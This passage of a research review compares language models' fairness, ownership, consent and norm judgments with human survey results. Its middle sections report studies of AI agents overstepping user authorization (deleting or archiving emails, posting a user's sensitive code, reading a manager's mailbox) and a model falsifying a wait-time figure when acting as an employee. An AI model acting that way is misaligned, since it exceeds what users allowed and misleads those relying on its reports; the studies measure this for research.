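The models almost always valued the wine at what it would now sell for and ignored its original price. Most Canadians objected when a grocer raised the price of peanut butter already in stock, apparently because they compared the new price with what he had paid. Giving the models the grocer question would test whether they use the current price there too. If they do, they should accept his increase more often than people did.

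In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared twelve models on sixteen questions from psychology. Some of the questions test directly whether choices depend on a reference point. In one, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the paired question, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first case and the gamble in the second, because they count gains and losses from the amount they first received.

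Bini and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as this one, but more rational answers to questions about beliefs, which have a correct answer. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while its predecessor got only two right. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power help it find correct answers.

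Fairness questions have no agreed correct answer, so this pattern suggests that advanced models would answer them much as people do. The result from Ciganovic and colleagues also suggests this. But the newest models Bini and colleagues tested date from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3), and their preference questions do not cover fairness between buyers and sellers.

A model's answers can also favor the option a question presents as the status quo. In another of Horton and colleagues' experiments, five models divided a safety budget between cars and highways. Calling a division the current budget raised the odds of choosing it by a factor of about 2.5 with GPT-4 and 1.4 with GPT-4o. In the 2023 version, none of 100 GPT-3 personas chose a 60–40 division when the question was neutral, but it was their most common choice when the question described it as the current budget.

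Customary pay also affected the models' choices in the hiring experiment, where they chose between a dishwasher with a year's experience and one with none. Imposing a $15 minimum wage increased the hired applicant's experience by about one month on average. When the question also stated that the typical wage was $12, the increase was about three months. Horton and colleagues suggest that without this information, a model may infer a typical wage from what the applicants ask for. The shovel question has a similar problem, because it gives no wholesale price and a model might infer higher costs from a higher retail price.

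A model's answers may also depend on whether it is asked to choose between options or to put a price on them. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a LessWrong post about four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reports that they tended to choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. In its opening example, a business could pursue an 80 percent chance of a $300 job or a 20 percent chance of a $1,400 job. (The post calls these equal in expected value, but they are worth $240 and $280.) A model might likewise rate a wage cut as fair and still recommend compensation for it, so it would be sensible to ask about both fairness and compensation.

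### Have the models read the answers?

The 1986 survey is famous, so its questions and results are probably in the training data of every large model. A model could give human-like answers simply because it has memorized the study. Ciganovic and colleagues saw signs of this in their models' answers, including some that identified a question as a case of money illusion and cited the original paper.

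In 2023, Horton replied that GPT-3 did not seem to have memorized such results. When he asked it what percentages of people had chosen one option in four versions of a well-known experiment, it answered 59, 57, 43 and 16. The correct figures were 31, 78, 100 and 52. But a model's answers can still reflect an experiment's general finding even if it can't reproduce the percentages.

The 2026 revision offers better evidence. Horton and colleagues translated the shovel question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten alternative versions, such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday, and ten "adversarial" ones intended to produce different answers. They collected 2,400 answers for each set. Higher prices still received lower ratings, and right-leaning personas generally gave higher ratings than left-leaning ones. But in translation, the liberal persona rated price rises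 slightly more favorably than the moderate one, and the conservative persona's ratings were no different from the moderate's. Horton and colleagues suggest that these labels may mean different things in other languages.

This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was only repeating an answer associated with the words "snow shovel". It could still have learned that people dislike shops that raise prices when demand jumps, which would also apply to bread before a holiday. The adversarial versions are a weaker test than their name suggests, because GPT-4 wrote them itself and the analysis averages over all ten. If one version had reversed the usual verdict, the average might hardly have changed.

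Horton and colleagues also argue that memorization isn't necessarily bad. A student who memorizes the definition of an equilibrium can solve new games, unlike one who memorizes the solution to a single game and fails when the payoffs change. They add that in other experiments, models without personas answered quite differently from the original participants, even though the studies were almost certainly in the training data.

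Their student analogy suggests a stricter test. Suppose a store raises the price of shovels by $5 the morning after a snowstorm because its supplier has just charged it $5 more. Unlike the increase in the famous example, this one is fair under dual entitlement. A model that has learned the rule should accept the increase, while one that has learned to associate storms and price rises with unfairness should reject it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) makes small changes of this kind to moral questions more generally. In one pair, a customer tells a store owner that she gave him too little change in one version and too much in the other. That one-word difference determines who owes money to whom.

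### One model, many answers

In about half of the 24 combinations of persona and price, GPT-4 gave the same rating all 100 times. The 2,400 answers therefore contain much less information than answers from 2,400 people would.

An earlier experiment shows how extreme this can be. People are more willing to cross town to save a fixed amount on a cheap item than on an expensive one, which suggests that they judge the saving against the item's usual price. In the original study, 68 percent would make the trip for the cheap item and 29 percent for the expensive one. When *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) asked a GPT model the question 1,040 times, it always chose to make the trip. Newer models' answers can also vary little. In a study of how people judge someone who assumes that a man is more likely than a woman to be a doctor, *Large Language Models Exhibit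 Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that most of Claude's ratings were the lowest possible, while GPT-4o's varied more.

Uniform answers can also make the difference between two averages look enormous. Researchers often measure an effect by dividing that difference by the typical spread of the answers. If two versions of a question average 2 and 3, the effect size is 1 when the spread is 1 point, but 20 when the spread is 0.05. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, ran 14 psychology studies on four models and obtained effect sizes as high as 21.6. None in the human studies exceeded 2.0. Increasing the randomness of the models' output usually reduced the effect sizes but also produced nonsense. At the highest setting, two of the models gave usable answers for only 5 of the 14 studies.

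Horton answers the objection that one model is only one participant by arguing that prompts can make it respond as many different people. He compares a persona to the card an experimenter gives a participant with information such as her cost of producing a good. Personas create variation, but the researcher decides what kind. With GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek, the human pattern of valuing gambles appeared most clearly when the prompt included the words "you are very bad at math". A persona can therefore produce the bias that an experiment is supposed to detect.

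Personas also make it too easy to match a human result. In 2023, Horton compared GPT-3's answers with the Canadian survey, assuming that its respondents were politically representative. Nobody recorded their politics, but the 2026 revision suggests that they may have leaned left because they lived in cities, which would fit GPT-4's answers better. Because GPT-4's left-leaning personas always objected to the $20 price and its libertarian persona generally approved of price rises, some mixture of personas could reproduce almost any percentage.

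Horton and colleagues show a way around this in their experiments on dividing money. They chose the mixture of selfish, fair-minded and efficiency-minded personas that best matched people's choices in six simple games, then used the same mixture to predict choices in more complicated ones. Its average squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without personas. Researchers could similarly choose a mixture that matches the 82 percent who objected to the shovel price, then use it unchanged to predict the answers about lettuce, bonuses and replacement workers. A mixture of personas that merely object to high prices and low pay would predict those answers incorrectly.

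## Language models on ownership, consent and the limits of permission

A model can match many people's answers about snow shovels just by objecting to high prices. That shortcut doesn't work for questions about who owns something, because every claimant wants the object and whatever one gets, another loses.

Xiao and colleagues gave their 42 ownership disputes to language models as well as to the 108 people they recruited in China. They tested 24 configurations, each a particular model with particular settings. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, to recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each configuration read the disputes in Chinese, as the people had, and divided 100 points among the claimants five times for each dispute.

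The researchers scored the similarity of two answers as 1 minus the share of points that would have to move to turn one into the other. Turning a 70–30 split into a 40–60 split means moving 30 points, so those answers have a similarity of 0.7. Across all 42 disputes, the average similarity was 0.700 between two people, 0.698 between a person and a model, and 0.829 between two models. On average, a model therefore differed from a person by about 30 points, about as much as two people differed from each other.

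### How a good match can hide disagreement

This result is only partly reassuring, because a model can be as similar to people, by this measure, as they are to each other while giving an answer that none of them gave. Suppose half of respondents say that a disputed bicycle belongs entirely to Ann, and half say it belongs entirely to Ben. Two people picked at random agree completely half the time and disagree completely the other half, so their average similarity is 0.5. A model that always answers 50–50 also has a similarity of 0.5 with every respondent.

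A model that always sides with Ann would also average 0.5, and so would a model that sides with Ann half the time and with Ben the other half. Only the model that splits its answers reproduces the disagreement. The other two are recognizable because their answers never vary, which is an extreme version of the 0.829 between models.

Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared the spread of answers, using a measure called energy distance. It is zero when a model gives the same mix of answers as people do. In the bicycle example, it would be about 0.71 for either model with a fixed answer. The 24 configurations averaged 0.34, from 0.19 for Qwen 3.8 Max to 0.52 for Gemma 3 12B. (Five answers are too few to measure a model's spread well, so the small sample may account for some of this distance.)

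People split into camps in 14 disputes. The models converged on one answer in 11 of these, and in the other three their answers were scattered rather than grouped into camps. The table gives the typical answers in five disputes.

| Dispute | Points for | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smith forges a sword from someone else's iron | The smith | Camps at 14 and 70 | 70 |
| A couple have shared a tent that one of them bought | The buyer | Camps at 51 and 100 | 70 |
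| A phone number passes to a second user by mistake | The first user | Camps at 0, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| A wave carries off amber that one person has dug out, and another person picks it up | The person who picks it up | 100 | Camps at 40 and 70 |
| Someone believes a remote cottage is abandoned, and lives in it and maintains it for years | The original owner | 89 | 45 |

People disagreed about the sword, and the models' answers matched the view of the larger group. People also disagreed about the tent. One group thought the buyer's partner had no claim to it, and the other thought the partner owned about half. The models' answers fell between these two views. In the cottage dispute, people mostly agreed on one claimant, while the models mostly agreed on a different one.

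The models also divided the points more evenly within single answers. On a scale from 0 (everything to one claimant) to 1 (equal shares), their answers averaged 0.79 and people's averaged 0.51. With two claimants, a 76–24 split scores about 0.8 and an 89–11 split about 0.5. Dividing the tent is itself a position in the dispute, and one of the camps rejects it, so the more even splits should not be mistaken for respect for both sides.

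Models can also match people's judgments in one case and differ from them in a similar one. Between the grass rabbit and the gold necklace, the maker's average share fell by 43 points among people but by only 21 among models. A model that matched people on the rabbit would therefore give the maker of the necklace about 22 points more than people did.

When others in a story had come to regard a later holder as the owner, models gave that holder about 16 points more on average, while people gave about 4 points fewer. As with the rabbit and the necklace, these stories differ in other ways too.

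All of these are default answers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that researchers could ask a model to take a particular perspective or to estimate how people's answers would be distributed. Either method might recover the views missing from the default answers.

### Consent after a lie

Arbel tested whether models share a view of consent that departs from the law. He repeated an experiment by Sommers in which a customer buys an item only to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk passes off a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the clerk describes the item truthfully but lies that the purchase will earn points. As with Brett's medical examination, Sommers's respondents saw more consent after the lie that mattered more to the customer, in this case the one about the points.

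Arbel gave the story to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, and had them answer as 202 personas. Each persona saw only one version, and each answer came from a separate session. The ratings run from 1 to 7.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Consent after the lie about the item | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent after the lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| How much the lie about the item mattered | 5.46 | 5.00 |
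| How much the lie about the points mattered | 6.31 | 6.41 |

On average, the models showed both effects. Seven of the eight attributed more consent after the lie about the points, and seven of the eight treated that lie as more important. Arbel says seven models reproduced both effects, but only six did if a different model failed to show each one. When he repeated the experiment without personas, seven models showed the first effect and all eight showed the second, so exactly seven showed both.

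He calculates that seven successes out of eight would be unlikely if each model had an even chance of success. The calculation assumes the models are independent, but companies train them on much of the same text, which probably includes Sommers's article.

The effects differ in size between people and models. Switching from the lie about the item to the lie about the points raised consent ratings by 1.04 among people and 0.35 among models. It raised ratings of how much the lie mattered by 0.85 among people and 1.40 among models.

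The overall level of the consent ratings matters more in practice. After the lie about the points, people's average rating was above the midpoint of 4, while the models' average was far below it. If a designer counted any rating above 4 as consent, this customer would have consented according to people's average rating but not the models'. Arbel speculates that post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to users, may have caused this difference. Skepticism about consent protects people from liars, but it could also lead a model to dismiss agreements that most people would honor.

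Arbel also repeated Christopher Jaeger's study of negligence, using seven models answering as personas. Jaeger told people that someone had failed to take a precaution before an accident. They rated the failure 5.0 points more negligent on a 21-point scale if 90 percent of others took the precaution than if only 10 percent did. Whether the precaution was cheap enough to be worth taking changed their ratings by only 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. The models' ratings changed by 9.7 points with how common the precaution was and by 4.4 points with whether it was worth its cost. The descriptive norm influenced both people's and models' judgments of how much care one person owes another, but it moved the models' ratings almost twice as far.

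In a third replication, a company told a customer that there would be no fee, then charged him $2.99 under a clause in the fine print. All eight models rated the fee highest on enforceability, lower on consent and lowest on fairness. People with and without legal training had put the three in the same order. The models therefore distinguished what a customer has to pay from what it is fair to charge him, at least in this case.

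### Going beyond what the user allowed

A language model can also act as an agent that uses software, for example to send emails or delete files. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has also archived some of the emails and deleted others. The deleted emails were only promotions, so Emily has lost nothing she wanted. Her position is like Nancy's when the intruder walked through her house and left everything as it was.

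The researchers built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure this kind of overstepping separately from any damage. Each task has an authorization contract that lists the user's instruction, the completion criteria, and the specific actions that would exceed the instruction. A run counts as complete if it meets at least one of the criteria, and as out of authorization if the agent takes any of the listed actions.

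In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. In one run, the agent posted some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from her account without her authorization, then reported the correct fix.

The benchmark has 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and healthcare. The researchers ran them on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They tested each model at two levels of reasoning effort and with three software packages for connecting it to its tools, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2 percent of the runs. The rate for individual combinations of model, effort and software ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent. In more than 90 percent of the runs with an unauthorized action, the agent also completed the task, so a test of task success alone would have counted those runs as successes.

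Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. They developed their benchmark tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had overstepped, and each task includes something that might tempt or mislead the agent, so ordinary errands may carry a lower risk. However, the benchmark counts only the actions listed in each contract and would miss any others.

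The researchers compared 91 pairs of tasks to see whether the stakes made a difference. Both tasks in a pair had the same instruction and forbidden action, but only one involved direct harm, such as a financial loss or a breach of privacy. Agents exceeded their authorization in 17.9 percent of runs with direct harm and 20.8 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents may be slightly more careful when an action would do damage, but seeing nothing at stake cannot explain most of their overstepping.

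Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. In another 87 pairs, they overstepped in 23.5 percent of runs when the pressure was ordinary, such as a permitted method that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut, and in 17.6 percent when someone had planted malicious instructions or a forged approval.

More reasoning did not help overall. The overall rate was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort, but it fell from 17.0 to 13.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 16.2 to 19.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

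Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that did not. Asking for permission may well prevent some violations, but agents were not randomly assigned to ask, and they may have asked more often in tasks where they would have stayed within bounds anyway. In about two-thirds of the runs in which an agent both consulted the user and overstepped, it consulted her only after its first unauthorized action. The simulated user always replied and refused anything out of bounds, whereas a busy person might approve a request without reading it.

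### What a request allows

Whether an agent has overstepped depends on how broadly we read the request. In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asks an AI agent to send her performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sends the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human reviewer thought this exceeded the request, but the language model that judged the runs did not.

In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of a request affects what an agent looks up. They wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of the same requests, all of which an agent could answer with the same few tools. For example, an agent asked for a bank balance needs to look up the balance but not the transaction history. Seven models used almost exactly the necessary tools when the request was precise, but about 2.7 times as many when it was vague.

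The researchers measured this excess against the literal request but acknowledge that a user may want more than she asks for. Someone who asks "How am I doing this month?" might be glad if the agent checks her spending. But human reviewers considered most of the extra lookups unwanted or were neutral about them, especially when the request was precise.

A model that is better at finishing tasks is not necessarily better at respecting limits. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models tasks with a tempting but unauthorized shortcut, such as reading a manager's mailbox to improve a draft email. The models that completed the most tasks took unauthorized actions in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 3 percent, but it completed only 27 percent of its tasks, so it may have lacked the ability to overstep more often.

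The shortcuts were mostly avoidable, since at least one run completed the task without overstepping in 86 percent of the tasks analyzed. The high rates are partly due to task selection, because Cao and colleagues used an automatic check that accepted a task only if trial models had overstepped in at least two of eight runs.

### Knowing and doing

An agent might delete Ben's files because it wrongly thinks they are Ann's, or it might delete them knowing they are Ben's. The ownership and consent studies recorded only judgments, and AuthorizationBench recorded only actions, so none of them can distinguish these two failures.

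The ownership study also tested all four models in AuthorizationBench. Their energy distances from people's answers were nearly the same, from 0.305 to 0.329, but their rates of overstepping ranged from 15.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23.7 percent for GLM 5.3. This is only weak evidence that models with similar judgments can behave differently, because there are just four models and deciding which of two strangers owns a sword is a different task from working out what one's own user has allowed.

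The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between moral judgment and behavior widens sharply once models act as autonomous agents. Its evidence is that models that score well on tests of judgment can act destructively in stress tests. But if the two kinds of test involve different norms, a model could do well on one and badly on the other without acting against its own judgment.

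In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave the same model the same situation twice. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital that will receive a bonus if its average emergency-room wait is below 30 minutes. The true figure is 38, and her job depends on the bonus. When he asked OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, what Dana should do, it chose to record 38 minutes. When he told it that it *was* Dana, it recorded 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

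This model's actions contradicted its own judgments in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed a gap between judgment and action, but three other small models had no detectable gap. One of those three, Tulu 3, starts from the same pretrained model as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and differs only in its later training, so the gap seems to depend on that training.

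Part of the gap between the models' judgments and actions may come from how Reblitz-Richardson collected the answers. The models could reason before giving a judgment but had to choose an action immediately, with a single letter. When the two models with a gap reasoned about the stakes before acting, their actions moved closer to their judgments. But when following a written rule would have harmed someone who was absent, reasoning moved OLMo-3 toward following the rule. Llama-3.1's actions shifted much less, and toward contacting the person whose approval the rule required. A model that behaves like OLMo-3 might not respect an entitlement that nobody had written down.

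He did not test ownership, and his models are much smaller than those in AuthorizationBench, but his method would work for ownership and for larger models. Suppose Ann asks an agent to free up space on a drive she shares with Ben, and Ben's old videos take up most of it. In a separate session, a researcher asks the same model whether Ann's assistant would need Ben's permission to delete them.

| The model's answer | What the agent does | What this suggests |
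|---|---|---|
| It needs Ben's permission | Deletes the videos without asking | It can state what Ben is owed but does not act on it |
| It does not need his permission | Deletes the videos without asking | It is wrong about what Ben is owed |
| It needs Ben's permission | Asks him or leaves the videos alone | Its judgment and its conduct agree |
| It does not need his permission | Asks him or leaves the videos alone | Something else protects Ben, such as general caution |

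The failures in the first two rows look the same if only the agent's actions are recorded, but they need different remedies. Better examples of ownership might correct the second failure but would do little for the first, since that model already gives the right answer.

An agent that always asked before deleting anything would protect Ben in either case, but only if it asked the right person. AuthorizationBench gives the agent a single user who can say what is allowed, but an agent asked to sell the cottage would have to decide whether it needed permission from the original owner, the occupant or both. The models in the ownership study slightly favored the occupant.

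## How entitlements and norms differ between societies

The people who awarded the cottage to its original owner all lived in China, and those who objected to the price of snow shovels all lived in two Canadian cities. People elsewhere might judge both cases differently. If so, a system that learned its baselines in one society could misjudge harm in another, by counting losses where nobody was owed anything or by missing losses that people there would recognize.

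### Prices and wages

In *Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets*, Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1991) found no difference between Muscovites and New Yorkers in how they felt about the unfairness of price increases, even though the Soviet state had set most prices for decades. They conducted identical telephone interviews with random samples of people in both cities in May 1990. The Muscovites did have cooler attitudes toward business and were somewhat less willing to use money to solve personal problems.

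This matters because attitudes formed under central planning might have taken a generation to change, a possibility that Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1992) raise. In 1994, a random sample of people in Tehran answered the same questions. According to *Popular Attitudes Toward Free Markets in Iran, the Former Soviet Union* (1995), their views on the fairness of profiteering were also similar.

Frey, Pommerehne and Gygi's *Economics indoctrination or selection* describes a 1987 written survey of students and randomly selected households in Zurich and West Berlin. Frey and Pommerehne's questions about fair pricing resembled the Canadian ones, and most Swiss and German respondents also objected to raising a price to deal with excess demand.

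The most detailed comparison is *A study of fairness judgments in China, Switzerland and Canada* (Gao, 2009). Gao put fourteen of the Canadian questions to 360 people in northern China, half of them students, and 202 people in Switzerland. The table shows the percentage who called each action unfair.

| Action | Canada | Switzerland | China, non-students | China, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grocer passes on a higher wholesale price | 21 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
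| A profitable company cuts wages by 5 percent | 77 | 80 | 72 | 53 |
| A company that is losing money cuts wages by 5 percent | 32 | 38 | 26 | 13 |
| A company cuts wages by 10 percent | 61 | 68 | 44 | 36 |
| A company stops a 10 percent bonus | 20 | 24 | 22 | 16 |
| A photocopying shop cuts its employee's wage | 83 | 81 | 67 | 47 |
| The shop pays a replacement the lower wage | 27 | 41 | 53 | 39 |
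| A landlord charges more because the tenant is unlikely to leave | 91 | 92 | 63 | 80 |
| A store raises the price of shovels or umbrellas in a storm | 82 | 71 | 47 | 42 |
| A store auctions its last popular doll | 74 | 32 | 36 | 34 |

All four groups thought it acceptable for the grocer to pass on his costs, and they objected much less to a wage cut when the company was losing money. These answers fit dual entitlement, so the principle describes more than the views of Canadians in the 1980s.

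The groups differed more over what an employee is owed because of his history with an employer. Among Canadians, the share who called it unfair to cut a current employee's wage was 56 percentage points higher than the share who called it unfair to pay a replacement less. The gap was 40 points in Switzerland, 14 among Chinese non-students and 8 among Chinese students, and either Chinese gap on its own could be due to chance. The size of the cut can't explain the smaller Chinese gaps, because the cut was largest in the Chinese version. After Gao adapted the sums to local pay, the employee lost 29 percent of his wage in that version, 22 percent in the Canadian one and 10 percent in the Swiss one.

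Gao had predicted that Chinese respondents would be more tolerant because theories of culture describe their society as more accepting of unequal power and more concerned with the group's interests. Responses to the doll auction don't fit that account, since the Swiss were as tolerant of it as the Chinese. More than twenty years separate the Canadian survey from the others, and people may have become used to auctions in the meantime, especially online.

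### How much is sampling or translation?

Gao's non-students were mostly people resting while they shopped or traveling by train, and most of the Swiss respondents were train passengers, whereas the Canadians were a random sample. Such differences can greatly affect the results. Gao's Chinese students were 20 points less likely than the non-students to object to the photocopying employee's wage cut, a bigger gap than between the Chinese non-students and the Canadians. But the students were 17 points more likely to object to the landlord's rent increase. Gao suggests this is because the students, unlike almost all of the non-students, generally had no job or income. They may therefore have seen a wage cut as a forgone gain rather than a loss, and cared more about a large expense such as rent.

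Gao took more care over translation. One person translated the questions into Chinese, another translated them back into English, and Gao compared the result with the original. Gao also replaced snow shovels with umbrellas because few people in China buy a shovel after a snowstorm. To check that this hadn't changed the answers, Gao asked another 61 students about shovels, and 49 percent called the price rise unfair, not significantly different from the 42 percent for umbrellas.

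Back-translation can't guarantee that "fair" and "acceptable" mean the same in two languages, and people may also use the same scale differently. When a factory passed on half of a $40 saving to its customers, for example, 21 percent of Canadians called it unfair, compared with 4 to 8 percent in each of the other groups. This difference may only reflect a greater readiness to complain in the Canadian interviews.

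Comparisons within a group are safer for this reason. If Canadians tend to say "unfair" more often, that should affect their answers about the employee and the replacement similarly, leaving the 56-point gap roughly unchanged. So the photocopying questions are better evidence of a real difference in entitlements than the shovel question, although the shovel question shows a more striking contrast between countries.

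Farmers in India often hire laborers by the day, so many workers have no long-term employer whose past wages could serve as a reference. Kaur nonetheless found in *Nominal Wage Rigidity in Village Labor Markets* that agricultural workers and employers considered cuts in money wages unfair, but were much less likely to object when inflation reduced what the wage could buy. The Canadians made a similar distinction. Microeconomic Insights' *Nominal wage rigidity in village labor markets* reports that Kaur surveyed 396 people in 34 villages, most of whom thought it unfair to cut wages even after a surge in unemployment.

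In a market for daily labor, the reference wage is probably the village's prevailing rate. According to the American Economic Association, almost half of the laborers said they would weed less carefully for a farmer who offered less than that. Custom can thus create an entitlement to a wage in very different labor markets, whether it applies to a particular employee or to a whole village.

### Who owns the toy

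Children's judgments about property also combine a common pattern with local variation. In *Ownership Reasoning in Children Across Cultures*, Rochat, Robbins and colleagues (2014) studied 176 children aged three and five at seven sites: two in Atlanta, one in Shanghai, one in a village in Vanuatu and three in Brazil. The Brazilian children came from a private daycare and a slum in Rio de Janeiro, or lived on the streets of Recife.

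An experimenter showed each child two identical dolls quarreling over a toy and asked whose it was. In different versions, one doll had made the toy, had always lived near it, or was poor while the other was rich. Overall, 84 percent of the children gave the toy to the doll that had made it, 76 percent to the one that had lived near it, and 66 percent to the poor one. Among five-year-olds, the share choosing the maker ranged from 79 percent in Vanuatu to 100 percent at the private daycare in Rio.

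These percentages are based on only 9 to 21 children of each age at each site. At three of the seven sites, the five-year-olds' preference for the maker fell just short of statistical significance. The consistency across sites is stronger evidence than the result from any one site.

Rochat and colleagues had expected first possession to be the most universal principle, but only 48 percent of children chose the doll that grabbed the toy first. This is a weak test, though, because the other doll had seen the toy first and announced it, so a child who believed that the first finder owns a toy could have chosen either doll.

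The researchers also offered toys that came apart into equal halves. In Shanghai, 42 percent of the children divided a toy at least once, while the Recife street children and the children in the Vanuatu village almost never did. The researchers had expected the Vanuatu children to divide toys most often, because people in the village live communally. Perhaps children who are used to sharing see no need to break a toy in two. Whatever the reason, an outsider cannot predict from the label "collectivist" how a society's members will settle a dispute over property.

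Children may also know whose property something is without always respecting it. In *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies*, Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2019) tested this with 152 children aged five to seven from four societies. They placed each child and a partner on different sides of an apparatus and used colors to mark whose resources were whose. Most children took only their own resources when the partner was present. Some children in every society still did so when the partner was away, but how strongly children respected ownership varied considerably between societies.

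When a partner is present, a child may leave his things alone to avoid a quarrel. What she does when he is absent is a better measure of whether she thinks she owes it to him to leave them alone. But a child who takes them may still understand that they are his, just as an adult who steals a bicycle usually knows that it belongs to someone else.

Possession itself does not have the same effect everywhere. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origin of the Endowment Effect*, studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. The experimenter gave out lighters and biscuits as parting gifts on her last day in each camp. Each person received one good, could see the other, and could swap. People who care only about which good is more useful should end up with the same one whichever they received first.

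The Hadza who lived in isolated areas behaved this way, while those with more exposure to markets tended to keep what they had received. (The researchers tested 91 people in all, according to Evonomics.) People may have learned from market exposure to treat a gift as theirs to keep. The isolated Hadza redistribute their goods completely, according to Yale Daily News, so being handed a lighter first may not mean much to them. But the Hadza weren't randomly assigned to live near markets, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how easily they could replace a lighter.

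People who show no endowment effect may still recognize property. The isolated Hadza were willing to exchange a gift when someone offered them a choice, but the experiment did not test how they would react if someone took it.

### 150 scenarios in 90 societies

The largest survey of this kind is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). In it, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviors, such as arguing, singing and kissing, were in each of 10 situations, such as being at a party or in a public park. The scale ran from −2.5 to +2.5.

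Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that the similarities between societies are much greater than the differences. Societies that emphasize individual rights and well-being tend to be more permissive in general but may be stricter about behavior that directly harms or disturbs others. Those that emphasize tradition and group loyalty are stricter about behavior that people consider vulgar, even when it harms nobody.

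This contrast is relevant to the earlier dispute over whether people condemn acts because they see harm in them, since two societies could agree that kissing in a park hurts no one and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. The contrast also shows that "strict" and "permissive" are too crude to describe a society's norms.

Norms also change over time. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues compared data from 2023–24 with data from twenty years earlier and found that people had become more accepting overall, but less accepting of the most vulgar and inconsiderate behavior.

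The samples were not nationally representative. On average, 70 percent of each society's participants were students, and the mean age was 28. Reassuringly, the societies' scores on three values, including belief in God, correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with scores from representative surveys. The average ratings from students alone correlated at 0.98 with those from the full samples, but the two were bound to be similar because students made up most of the full samples.

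Chance also exaggerates the differences. For a typical scenario, about a fifth of the variation between societies' average ratings comes from who happened to take part. Translation can't account for all of the rest, because people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire and still differed.

House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) compared cooperation in eight societies. In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, they argue that a shared tendency to follow local norms produces different behavior in different places. Entitlements may work similarly. For example, people everywhere may treat customary terms as owed, even though their customs differ.

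### Do language models know the differences?

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether models could predict the Global Study's results. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that people in a named society would give each scenario. Each model made every estimate five times.

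A model can be wrong about the size of the differences between societies, their pattern, or both. Suppose the average ratings of kissing in a park in three societies are −1, 0 and +1. A model that estimated −0.4, 0 and +0.4 would get the pattern right but understate the differences by more than half. If it estimated +1, 0 and −1 instead, the differences would be the right size but the pattern would be reversed.

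The models did poorly on both. The table shows how much their estimates varied between societies, as a fraction of the variation in the survey, and how well the estimates correlated with the survey figures across societies. Both are averages over the 150 scenarios. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Model | Variation, relative to the survey | Correlation with the survey | Squared error, relative to assuming no differences |
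|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

To get the last column, let *c* be the relative variation and *r* the correlation. If we set the survey's variance to 1 and ignore errors in the overall average, a model's mean squared error is

1 + *c*² − 2*rc*.

Predicting the same rating for every society would give an error of 1. For a scenario with average values of *c* and *r*, then, three of the models were hardly better than someone who assumed that all societies were alike. (They did better on scenarios where societies differ more, so they have some useful knowledge.)

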